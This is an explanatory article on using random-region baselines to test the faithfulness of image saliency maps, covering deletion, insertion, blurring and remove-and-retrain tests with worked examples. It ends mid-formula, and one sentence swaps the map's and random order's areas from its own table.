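# Random-region baselines in faithfulness tests of saliency and attribution maps

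## How deletion, insertion and blurring tests work

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and gives a probability for each class on its list, such as goldfish, truck or malignant lesion. An attribution map, often called a saliency map or heatmap, scores each pixel or patch by how much it contributed to one of those probabilities. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) points out that it is hard to say which method of making maps works best because nobody has the correct scores to compare a map with. Researchers therefore test maps by removing or blurring the high-scoring parts of the image, or restoring those parts to an empty one, and recording how the probability changes.

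### Maps, regions and faithfulness

Two kinds of map are common in this literature. A gradient map, as described in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), scores each pixel by how steeply the class score changes when that pixel changes slightly. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the gradients that flow into a network's last convolutional layer to weight that layer's feature maps, then sums them into a coarse heatmap of the image. For the VGG network, the heatmap has only 14 × 14 cells and is stretched to the size of the image, so Grad-CAM tends to highlight blobs where a gradient map highlights scattered specks.

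Many tests require a definite region rather than continuous scores. This attributed region is the highest-scoring part of the map, up to a stated share of the image, such as the top 10% of pixels.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. A faithful map can therefore look wrong to a person. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the probability for "car" depends partly on the road, a faithful map has to highlight the road, even though this would lower its score against a box drawn around the car. People in medicine worry more about the opposite error, where a map looks right but is unfaithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026)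 warns that altering the area a heatmap highlights can have little effect on the prediction, even when that area matches a lesion.

### The deletion test

Petsiuk and colleagues gave the deletion test its usual form. It needs only the image, the map and the ability to run the model:

1. Rank all pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Run the model on the untouched image and record the probability of the predicted class.
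3. Remove the next share of pixels in the ranking by overwriting them with a replacement, which in the original version is plain zero.
4. Run the model on the altered image and record the probability of the same class, even if another class now comes out on top.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing of the original image remains.
6. Plot the probability against the share removed, and take the area under the curve.

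If the highest-scoring pixels really carried the prediction, the probability collapses early and the area is small. Lower is better.

Suppose someone runs the test in four coarse steps and gets these values:

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the class | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the strips beneath them. Each strip is 0.25 wide, and its height is the average of the probabilities at its two ends. The first strip's area is 0.25 × (0.90 + 0.50)/2 = 0.175, and the other three are 0.100, 0.0625 and 0.0375, for a total of 0.375.

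Real tests use finer steps. Poolpol and colleagues removed 5% of the image at a time, and Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, used 224 steps of 224 pixels each, which together cover a 224 × 224 image. Step size matters because papers do not all compute the area in the same way. Gevaert and colleagues average the model's outputs after each removal, excluding its output on the untouched image. On the five values above, their rule gives 0.275, while the trapezoid rule gives 0.375. If the same fall from 0.90 to 0.10 took 224 steps, the two results would differ by less than 0.002.

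Published areas under the curve can also be incomparable because tests stop at different points or record different outputs. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels because, they argue, a mostly erased image is too unlike the training data for the output to mean much. They record the raw class score, before the model converts it into a probability. *Saliency-R1* (2026) tests a vision-language model, which produces text and has no fixed list of classes. It records the log-likelihood of the model's own response, rescaled so that the blank image and the original mark the two ends of the range.

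### Insertion and the order of removal

In the insertion test, Petsiuk and colleagues begin with a heavily blurred copy of the image, restore pixels from the highest score down, and record the probability at each step. A good map brings the prediction back quickly, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. They start from a blur because a patch pasted onto a plain canvas has a sharp outline, and that shape can affect the prediction. For example, the model may give an oval patch a high score for "balloon" whatever it contains. They also observed that the blurred start raises every method's insertion scores, which is another reason not to compare scores across papers that use different starting images.

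Gevaert and colleagues note that inserting the most important pixels first is equivalent to deleting the least important ones first. For example, restoring the top 25% of pixels to an empty canvas produces the same image as removing the bottom 75% from the original. The equivalence holds only if both tests use the same replacement for missing pixels. The original tests don't, since deletion replaces pixels with black and insertion starts from a blurred image.

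Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, called removal from the highest score down "most relevant first" (MoRF) and the reverse "least relevant first" (LeRF). In MoRF order, a good map produces a steep fall and a small area. In LeRF order, the early removals should hardly matter, so a good map produces a long plateau and a large area. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a "deletion score" for which higher is better, because it removes pixels in LeRF order. Anyone who mistook it for the usual deletion area would rank the methods in reverse order.

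The version that Samek and colleagues ran in 2015 also differs in its summary figure. They overwrote 9 × 9 squares with random pixel values, 100 squares per image, or 15.7% of the picture, and reported the area *over* the curve. That is the average drop below the original output, counting the untouched image as a drop of zero:

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ [f(original) − f(after k removals)], for k = 0 to L

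Here f is the model's output for the class, L is the number of removals, and the published figure is an average over all images. In the example, the drops are 0, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, so the formula gives 0.50. A larger value is better.

Many papers combine the two tests by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. Englebert and colleagues did so in 2022, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same difference as its faithfulness score. A single score is convenient, but it doesn't show how much each test contributed.

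### Blurring in place of blanking

A photograph can't be retaken without the object in it, so Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, simulated deletion by replacing part of the image with a constant colour, random noise or a blur. They mostly used blur because constants and noise more easily create sharp colour contrasts that don't occur in natural images and can disrupt a network's output by themselves.

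Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Edges, texture and lettering disappear, but coarse colour and layout remain, so a blurred goldfish is still an orange smudge in blue water. The blurring test follows the six steps above, except that at step 3 the pixel takes its value from a blurred copy of the image. *FRInGe* (2026) does this for both deletion and insertion, averaging over a window about a tenth of the image's shorter side, or 23 pixels for a 224 × 224 image.

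When a region is blurred, a steep fall in the predicted probability is evidence that the prediction depended on fine detail there. If a classifier recognises goldfish mainly by their orange colour, blurring the right pixels may barely lower the probability, and a perfectly faithful map will then score badly. Petsiuk and colleagues kept a constant value for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings and from the coarse information that survives the blur. The width of the blur also affects what the test measures, because a very wide blur comes close to a constant colour, as *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) notes. The choice of replacement can change which of two maps scores better.

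### One removal or a whole curve

In a single-step test, the tester removes the attributed region once, at a fixed size, and reports the drop, rather than summarizing many removals with a curve. In the example, removing the top 25% gives a drop of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40.

Shanklin and colleagues describe two single-step measures that were first used on text, where the units are words or parts of words, but carry over directly to pixels. Comprehensiveness is the model's score on the full input minus its score with the region removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the score on the full input minus its score with *only* the region kept, and lower is better. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, a map might highlight one of two goldfish in a photograph. That fish alone may be enough to keep the probability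 high, so sufficiency is excellent. When it is removed, the other fish still supports the prediction, so comprehensiveness is poor. Whether the map is faithful depends on whether the highlighted region is meant to be sufficient for the prediction or necessary to it.

Fong and Vedaldi introduced an early single-step test for images. They cut each map at a series of thresholds, drew the tightest box around what remained, blurred the inside of the box and ran the classifier. They then looked for the smallest box that achieved each level of suppression, from 80% to 99%. In one image, a rival method had highlighted the back bumper of a truck, but blurring a box there raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850 instead of lowering it.

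The single-step test uses a region of definite size, shape and place, which makes it easy to compare with another region, but the cut-off is arbitrary. A curve avoids choosing a cut-off but includes late stages in which most of the image is already gone. Recent papers often compromise by reporting results at a few fixed cut-offs. *Saliency-R1* reports values at 5%, 15% and 30% of pixels, and *What Pixels Are Enough?* adds fixed budgets of 10% and 20% to its full curves.

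### What a random-region baseline is not

A random-region baseline is the same test run on the same image and model, but with the regions or the removal order chosen at random. Three other things in this literature have confusingly similar names.

The replacement is the most common source of confusion, because many papers call it "the baseline". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use "baseline" and "reference" for the input that represents missing information. They list all zeros, the average input and a blurred image among the usual choices. In this sense, a "black baseline" means that the removed region is filled with black, and the term doesn't specify which region is removed.

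RISE, the attribution method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside their two tests, uses random masks to make its map. It draws thousands of small random grids of zeros and ones, 7 × 7 in their experiments, enlarges each into a soft-edged mask the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and darkens the picture wherever the mask is low. It then runs the model on every masked picture and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the model gives the class being explained. Pixels that were visible when the probability was high get high scores. The finished map is therefore not random, and it needs a random-region baseline as much as any other map does.

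A different check randomises the model's weights instead of removing pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) overwrote a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputed the map for the same image at each stage. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map even from a fully randomised network, so its maps could hardly be explaining anything the network had learned. A map that depends on the weights can pass this check and still highlight the wrong part of the image.

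### Is 0.375 a good score?

A lower deletion area is better, but an area of 0.375 can't be judged against scores from other images and another model. In 2018 Petsiuk and colleagues reported much lower averages, 0.108 for RISE and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, using the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet photographs. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, a random removal order scored from 0.355 to 0.512 on one classifier, depending only on how they removed the patches. An area of 0.375 would be worse than chance at the low end of that range and far better than chance at the high end, and the five probabilities in the example don't show which applies.

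## Why a prediction drop needs a random comparison

To judge a deletion area of 0.375, a tester can rerun the test on the same image and model with a random removal order. Suppose two models give the same five probabilities under the map's order but respond differently to a random one:

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map's order, either model | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.375 |
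| Random order, sturdy model | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Random order, fragile model | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

The map scores 0.55 on both models. On the sturdy model, a random order scores 0.375, so the map's margin over random is 0.175. On the fragile model, the margin is only 0.005, so a random order does almost as well as the map.

The case for making this comparison rests on four premises:

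1. Removing any region damages the image, whether or not the region held evidence for the class.
2. The amount of damage depends on the model, the image and how much the tester removes.
3. A raw drop in the prediction therefore mixes lost evidence with general damage.
4. The drop from a random region of the same image estimates the general damage.

Experiments support the first three well. The last is only roughly true, because a random region also removes some evidence.

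### Damage without lost evidence

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how removing random pixels from ImageNet photographs affects classification. Their ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour. When they trained new networks from scratch on images altered in this way, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels was enough to classify most images, so the original network must have failed largely because of distribution shift, meaning that it had never seen images like these. The figures don't give an exact split between the effects of distribution shift and lost evidence, since the new networks may have learned to rely on different features.

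General damage can also be small. Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, tested a vision-language model on V* Bench, a set of questions about fine visual detail. Their model includes an attention module that marks the parts of the image relevant to each step of its reasoning. They masked the regions with the highest attention, and in a separate run masked the same number of regions at random:

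| Masking | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | – |
| Random regions | 77.7% | −6.1 |
| Attended regions | 36.5% | −47.3 |

The margin over random is 41.2 points. Without the random run, a reader couldn't tell whether the model failed because the mask removed the relevant details or because the model doesn't work well on masked images.

*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret in which random scores did about as well as attribution methods when pixels were removed from the highest score down. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation was that removing pixels in this order tends to create artefacts, which affect the output more than the loss of important pixels does. Khakzar and colleagues therefore removed the lowest-scoring pixels first in their own test.

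### A random region removes evidence too

Write E for the part of a drop that comes from lost evidence and D for the part that comes from general damage. For an attributed region A and a random region R:

drop(A) = E(A) + D(A)

drop(R) = E(R) + D(R)

margin = [E(A) − E(R)] + [D(A) − D(R)]

This separates two ways the fourth premise can fail. It is a way to account for the drop more than a model of how networks behave, since evidence and damage can interact.

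One is that the random region may hold evidence, so E(R) isn't zero. Suppose evidence adds up pixel by pixel and every pixel has the same chance of removal. A random 25% of the pixels then holds, on average, 25% of the evidence. Even a perfect map, whose top quarter holds all the evidence, would get credit for only three quarters of it. The loss grows with the share removed. At 100%, every removal order has removed all the pixels, so all three rows of the opening table end at 0.10.

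If the damage is equal, this error makes the margin too small. A map that beats random has done so despite the error, but the size of the margin is a poor measure of how much evidence the region held. A tester could reduce the error by drawing random regions only from outside the attributed region. The test would then compare the attributed region with parts of the image that the map scored low, and a reader would need to know that before comparing the margin with others.

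How much evidence a random region removes depends on the images. V* questions concern fine details, which a random mask will often miss, so the 6.1-point drop is probably due almost entirely to the damage masking does to the image, not to lost evidence. Any method that located the object named in the question would probably have caused a larger drop, whether or not it reflected how the model worked. In a cluttered scene, a random region is much more likely to remove something useful.

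The other failure is that D(A) and D(R) may differ, which can raise or lower the margin. A solid block and a scatter of single pixels can cover the same area but disturb a network by very different amounts. A region in the centre may also matter more than one in a corner, whatever attribution the map gives them. The random region estimates the damage only as far as it resembles the attributed region in respects like shape and position.

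### An early random ordering

Samek and colleagues used a random ordering in their 2015 preprint, which was published in a journal in 2017. They plotted the area over the removal curve for each kind of map relative to the result for randomly ordered squares. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and repeated the process 10 times to reduce the effect of chance. They filled the squares with uniform random values because they considered a region highly relevant if replacing its content in *arbitrary* ways lowered the score.

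They compared three kinds of map. Sensitivity maps are the gradient maps already described. Deconvolution maps come from running a network's activations backwards to the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant, until every pixel has a share. LRP beat the random baseline by the largest margin on all three datasets, and deconvolution also clearly beat it.

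The sensitivity maps gave mixed results when Samek and colleagues applied the same scene classifier to two collections of photographs. On MIT Places, which had supplied the classifier's training data, the maps beat the random baseline, at least over the early removals. On SUN397 they did worse than random. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the SUN397 images lying outside the training data, where a network's gradients are less dependable. A tester therefore can't assume that a baseline result from one set of images will hold for another.

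The margins were also much smaller on both scene collections than on ImageNet's pictures of objects. Samek and colleagues explain that cluttered scenes contain evidence "almost everywhere in the image", whereas the background matters less for recognising an object. Because of this E(R) problem, a small margin on SUN397 may reflect either a poor map or a picture in which no small region matters much more than another.

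### Differences, ratios and normalised curves

The margin is the random baseline's score minus the map's score for deletion, and the map's score minus the random baseline's score for insertion, so higher is better in both tests. It keeps the units of the original score, but the model's starting confidence limits its size. An image that starts at a probability of 0.30 can hardly produce a deletion margin above 0.30.

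Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, used a ratio instead. CALM is a classifier whose final layers estimate, for every location, the joint probability that the deciding cue lies there and that the image belongs to a given class. Those probabilities serve as its attribution map. Kim and colleagues blurred the top k% of pixels and computed

R_k = A_k / A_k^r,

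where A_k is the classifier's accuracy after this removal and A_k^r is its accuracy after erasing k% of the pixels at random. A value of 1 means no better than random, and lower is better. On bird photographs and on a set of everyday objects, the better version of CALM came close to zero for k between 10 and 50. On ImageNet it still beat the other methods, but by less.

Dividing each classifier's accuracy by its own accuracy under random erasing helps when the classifiers differ. CALM, for example, alters the network, and its ImageNet accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 74.5% for the standard version. The ratio removes some of that difference.

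The ratio of a map's score to the random score is misleading when the random score is close to its minimum. Without retraining, Hooker and colleagues' network classified only 0.5% of images correctly after 90% of the pixels were removed at random. A map that lowered accuracy to 0.25% would have a ratio of 0.5, though it beat random removal by only a quarter of a percentage point. A map that lowered accuracy to 30% where random removal left 60% would have the same ratio with a 30-point advantage. In insertion tests, the problem occurs at the start, when random restoration has recovered almost nothing and a tiny advantage produces a huge ratio.

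Ratios also require a meaningful zero, which raw class scores lack. Kim and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every class's raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the raw score is 6 after removing the attributed region and 8 after removing a random one, a ratio of 0.75. Adding 10 to every raw score changes the ratio to 16/18, or 0.89, but the difference is still 2. Tests that record raw class scores should therefore report differences.

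A normalised curve applies the ratio at every step. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) used Gaussian noise as the random map and rescaled their accuracy curves so that the random line always equals one. For the sturdy model in the example, the normalised values are 1, 0.625, 0.5, 0.667 and 1, with an area of 0.70. Dividing the two original areas gives 0.375/0.55 = 0.68. The results differ because normalising weights every step equally, including those with a low random score. The gap is small here but can be large when the random curve stays near zero for many steps, so a paper should report the random curve as well as the normalised one.

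Nielsen and colleagues tested six attribution methods on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They removed pixels (deletion) or restored them (insertion) in steps of 5%, up to 45%, and replaced removed pixels with the mean colour. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, every method except Grad-CAM beat random at deletion, and Grad-CAM was significantly worse than random. At insertion, only Grad-CAM beat random. They had computed Grad-CAM at the first convolutional layer instead of the usual last one, so the result is weak evidence about Grad-CAM as most people use it. But it shows that a map can beat random on one test and lose to it on the other.

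They distrusted both tests because of the contradiction and proposed EvalAttAI, which repeatedly adds a scaled copy of the map to the image, rather than removing anything, and records the fall in accuracy. The random baseline is noise added in the same way. Plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, consistently reduced accuracy faster than the noise did. This is expected, since a gradient shows how to change the pixels so that the output moves fastest. The comparison also depends on scale. If the map's values are larger than the noise, the map changes the image more at every step, and accuracy may fall faster for that reason alone.

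### When a random order scores zero

Some papers that subtract the deletion area from the insertion area treat zero as chance level. Chance level is guaranteed to be zero only under two conditions, which follow from a short derivation.

Let g(t) be the model's output, averaged over random orders, when a random share t of the pixels is missing. After random deletion of a share t, the average output is g(t). After random insertion of a share t, a share 1 − t is still missing. Those missing pixels are also a random set, so the average output is g(1 − t), provided that both tests put the same replacement in the gaps. Then:

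deletion area = ∫ g(t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

insertion area = ∫ g(1 − t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

Substituting u = 1 − t turns the second integral into the first, so the areas are equal and the expected difference is zero. With a finite number of steps, this equality requires each share t on the deletion curve to be matched by a share 1 − t with the same weight. In the example, the sturdy model's random insertion curve is its deletion curve in reverse (0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90), with the same area, 0.55.

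The result holds on average over orders. A single random order can give a difference above or below zero, but the differences from that order and its exact reverse cancel.

When both conditions hold, the combined score already contains the comparison with chance. The random insertion and deletion areas are equal, so adding the map's two margins makes them cancel:

(insertion area − random) + (random − deletion area) = insertion area − deletion area

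Using different replacements breaks this equality. Suppose the insertion test starts from a blurred image, as in the original version, and random restoration on the sturdy model gives 0.20, 0.50, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90. The insertion area is then 0.66, and a random order, which uses no information about the model, gets a combined score of about 0.11. A map with a combined score of 0.10 would look good but be worse than chance.

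Stopping early breaks the symmetry. Suppose both tests on the sturdy model use the mean colour as the replacement and stop at 50%. Deletion then covers the high half of the random curve (area 0.3875) and insertion covers the low half (0.1625), so a random order scores 0.1625 − 0.3875 = −0.225. Nielsen and colleagues stop at 45%, but they don't have this problem because they report the two tests separately, each against its own random line.

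The averaging rule can also matter. Gevaert and colleagues leave out the starting image, which in the example gives 0.45 for random deletion and 0.65 for random insertion. In general, under this rule, a random order's insertion score minus its deletion score is (output on the full image − output on the empty one) / number of steps, which in the example is 0.20 with four steps and less than 0.004 with 224. Running the random order through the same code as the map avoids having to check this by hand.

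### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to deal with distribution shift by training new networks on the altered images. They called the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain", and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. It has four steps:

1. Make a map for every training and test image with a trained network.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the mean colour.
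3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

The experiments used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, bird photographs and pictures of food, and averaged results over five networks trained for each setting. They tested 18 kinds of map, which required 540 altered datasets. They also included two controls that ignored the model. One removed pixels at random, and the other used a Sobel filter, which highlights edges by scoring how strongly brightness changes around each pixel.

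Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels each map highlighted and then retrained the model. Gradient maps, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one) all did worse than random removal for every dataset and every share removed, and the gap was widest at 90%. None of the three beat the edge filter either. Without retraining, the same maps had appeared to work, because removing the highlighted pixels made accuracy fall quickly.

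SmoothGrad, with 15 noisy copies per image, didn't beat random either. Two similar methods beat random by a wide margin. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Squaring makes strongly negative scores count as important. But squaring a single map, without averaging, beat random only slightly, and Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the rest of the gain.

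ROAR measures accuracy on a retrained network rather than the one that produced the maps, and the retrained network can learn to use whatever evidence remains in the images. If two parts of an image carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, even if the original network used only one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limits but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network.

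One demonstration by Hooker and colleagues shows that the two questions can have very different answers. They fitted a linear model to artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried any signal about the label. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that carried no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues count the early fall as an error of the test without retraining. But in their formula all 16 features share a source of noise, so a linear model can use the 12 signal-free features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. Removing those 12 would hurt the fitted model because it relied on them, so the early fall is arguably the correct result for a test of faithfulness to that model.

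Later work found that ROAR also favours smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, removing pixels by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation didn't lower the retrained accuracy until 70% were gone. Grad-CAM did much better, and one of the paper's own maps matched it after smoothing. Khakzar and colleagues saw a similar pattern. In their altered images, grainy maps had left parts of the object visible, and a retrained network could learn from what remained, while Grad-CAM's smooth blobs had covered the object completely. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD. The outline of the removed area can also leak information about the class to the retrained network.

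ROAR's random control removes pixels independently, so its masks are very grainy. A smooth map may therefore score better than the control partly because it is smooth. This difference in graininess does not as easily explain Hooker and colleagues' negative result, because the gradient maps were grainy too and still scored worse than the control.

### Which null hypothesis a win over random rejects

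A null hypothesis is the claim that a test tries to reject. For a single-step test, the null hypothesis is that, with a given model, replacement and region size, removing the attributed region lowers the prediction on average over the images by no more than removing a region drawn by the stated random rule. For a deletion curve, it is that the average area under the map's curve is no lower than the average area for a random order. The tester may reject the null hypothesis if the map beats random by more than chance variation can explain.

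Beating a random baseline shows only that a map does better than the particular random rule used. Zhu and colleagues conclude from the 41.2-point margin that their model's attention "faithfully captures" the critical regions. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that the attended regions matter far more to the answers than the same number of randomly chosen ones. The attention masks may have outperformed random masks because the attention tracks what the model uses, or because it finds the object named in the question, which a separate object detector could also do. Comparing the attention masks with masks from such a detector would help separate these explanations.

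Beating a random baseline doesn't show that the scores inside the map's region are in the right order, or that no other region matters more. It also doesn't show that the map depends on the model. An edge filter doesn't use the network, but it could still beat the baseline wherever the evidence for the prediction lies along edges.

Failing to beat the random baseline is equally limited evidence. In the photograph with two goldfish, removing the highlighted fish may lower the probability no more than removing a random region would. The test would then not reject the null hypothesis, even if that fish had contributed as much as the map indicated.

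## Matching the size and shape of the region

Whether an attribution map beats random regions depends partly on how those regions are drawn, so a tester has to decide which properties they should share with the attributed region. The first property to match is area, because removing a larger region usually lowers the prediction more, wherever the region is.

### Area

*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) shows how area can decide a result. PixelSHAP masks objects in a photograph and scores each one by how much the model's written answer changes. Goldshmidt tested it on questions that each concern one known object, alongside two rules that ignore the model. One always picks the largest object, and the other picks the object nearest the centre. The largest object was the right one for 22.67% of questions, and the central object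 for 37.46%. But masking the largest object changed the answers more, with a similarity drop of 23.72 compared with 20.89, so a test based only on the drop would rank the less accurate rule higher.

The outline of the mask had a similar effect. On GPT-4o, the drop rose from 24.76 with masks that followed each object's exact outline to 30.26 with rectangular boxes. The share of questions for which PixelSHAP ranked the right object first fell from 57.61% to 53.18%. Goldshmidt attributes this to boxes covering more of the image, often including parts of neighbouring objects.

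The threshold that turns an attribution map's scores into a region also sets the region's area. Suppose a tester keeps every pixel that scores at least half the map's maximum. A map with one sharp peak might yield a region covering 2% of the image, while a diffuse map yields one covering 40%. Removing the second region will probably cause the larger drop in the model's score, even if the first map is better.

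A percentile threshold avoids this by fixing the share of the image instead of the score. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) ranks the cells of a 14 × 14 grid and masks them at every fifth percentile from 0 to 100. The match is still approximate, since 10% of 196 cells is 19.6. Ties can cause larger errors. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so a large part of its map may share that score. A threshold at that score includes either all of those cells or none. The safest rule is to count the pixels removed from the attributed region in each image and remove the same number from the random region.

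Equal areas matter just as much when the tester keeps the region and removes the rest. *DANCE* (2020) keeps the same number of features for every map here. Otherwise, a map that gave every pixel a score of 1 would leave the whole image intact and get the best result.

Some tests start with equal numbers of pixels but end up comparing regions of unequal area. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) describes an older test that takes the top 10% to 50% of pixels, draws the smallest rectangle around them and checks whether the classifier makes the same prediction from that rectangle alone. The test clearly separated random pixels from real attribution maps only on a vision transformer, a network that reads an image as a grid of patches. Unequal area is a likely reason it did not do so on other networks. The top 10% of a compact map may fit in a rectangle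 not much larger than 10% of the image. A random 10% of pixels almost always reaches all four edges, because the chance that a given row of 224 pixels contains none of them is about one in 18 billion. The rectangle around them is then the whole image, so the prediction stays the same.

Deletion curves match the size of the removed region, since the map's order and the random order remove the same number of pixels at every step. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), for example, each step removes 1% of the image, or 502 pixels. But according to the same paper, a map can score well on deletion because of the shape of the removed region rather than its content.

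### Scattered pixels, patches and blocks

A simple measure of a region's shape is the number of borders between removed and kept pixels, counting only neighbours above, below, left and right. Ten per cent of a 224 × 224 image is about 5,018 pixels. A 71 × 71 square has about that area, and if it doesn't touch the image's edge it has 4 × 71 = 284 borders.

For scattered pixels, the count is an average. The image contains 2 × 224 × 223 = 99,904 pairs of neighbours. If each pixel has a 10% chance of removal, a pair joins a removed pixel to a kept one with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which gives about 18,000 borders. The same method works for 16 × 16 patches, the units of many vision transformers:

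| Removed region | Pixels | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| One 71 × 71 square | 5,041 | 284 |
| 20 patches in one 4 × 5 block | 5,120 | 288 |
| 20 patches chosen at random | 5,120 | about 1,070 |
| Single pixels chosen at random | 5,018 | about 18,000 |

The square and the scattered pixels damage the image differently. Nearly every scattered pixel has a kept neighbour of similar colour, so objects and layout remain recognisable, but about a third of the kept pixels touch a removed one, which disturbs fine texture across the image. With the square, fewer than 1% of the kept pixels touch a removed one. But the pixel at its centre is 36 pixels from the nearest kept one, so any object entirely inside the square disappears.

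On a vision transformer with 16 × 16-pixel patches, removing the scattered pixels alters all 196 patches, while removing 20 whole patches leaves the other 176 intact.

Older work on patch size found problems at both extremes. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) varied the size of the patch removed from a picture of an elephant. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, removing a single pixel changed the prediction. The networks were early ones, but the finding is a reason not to assume that removing isolated pixels is harmless. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) warns that a very small patch can't cover a pattern, while a very large one no longer tests a particular place. In both papers, a larger patch also removes more pixels, so neither separates the effect of shape from that of area. Poolpol and colleagues also list the size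 of the removed units among the choices that can change a faithfulness result.

The difference in shape complicates the most common comparison, between a smooth map and a random order of single pixels. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a deletion area of 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for a control that ranks pixels arbitrarily, averaged over 200 images. The insertion areas were 0.888 and 0.605. The paper concludes that the highlighted region is the evidence the network relies on.

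The margins are large, and Grad-CAM may well have found the signing hand. But, as with ROAR's grainy random control, some of the 0.130 margin in deletion could come from removing *any* solid region. Deleting solid blobs in random order would show how much.

Matching the units is the easiest improvement. If a map scores patches, the tester should draw random patches of the same size. Samek and colleagues did this in 2015, when they removed 9 × 9 squares in the map's order and in random order. But the whole regions can still differ in shape. The top patches of a map often lie together, and in the table, 20 random patches have almost four times as many borders as 20 patches in a block.

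Superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour, need more care because they differ in size. Five random superpixels may cover much more of the image than the five a map ranks highest, so the tester has to match their total area as well as their number. Their edges also tend to follow the edges of objects, and the hole left by an object can reveal what was there. Goldshmidt gives this as the reason masks with exact outlines did worse than expected at identifying objects. Models can also misinterpret the masked patch itself, depending on what fills it.

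For a smooth map, a tester can make a random map of similar smoothness by blurring random noise and ranking the pixels by value. A wider blur makes larger blobs, so the tester can adjust the width until the random regions have, on average, about as much border as the attributed region at the same area. This works for a single region and for a full deletion curve.

### Whether the random region may overlap the attributed one

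Allowing a random region to overlap the attributed region lowers the margin. Suppose the effects of removing individual pixels add up. Removing the whole image lowers the probability by 0.8, and removing the attributed region, which covers 10% of the image, lowers it by 0.5.

- **Overlap allowed:** the random region accounts on average for 10% of the whole drop, or 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08. The margin is 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.42.
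- **Overlap excluded:** the random region comes from the other 90% of the image, which accounts for a drop of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. It covers a ninth of that area, so its expected drop is 0.3/9 = 0.033, and the margin is 0.467.

The two margins have a fixed relation. Write T for the drop from removing the whole image, A for the drop from removing the attributed region, and a for the region's share of the image. Then:

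margin with overlap = A − aT

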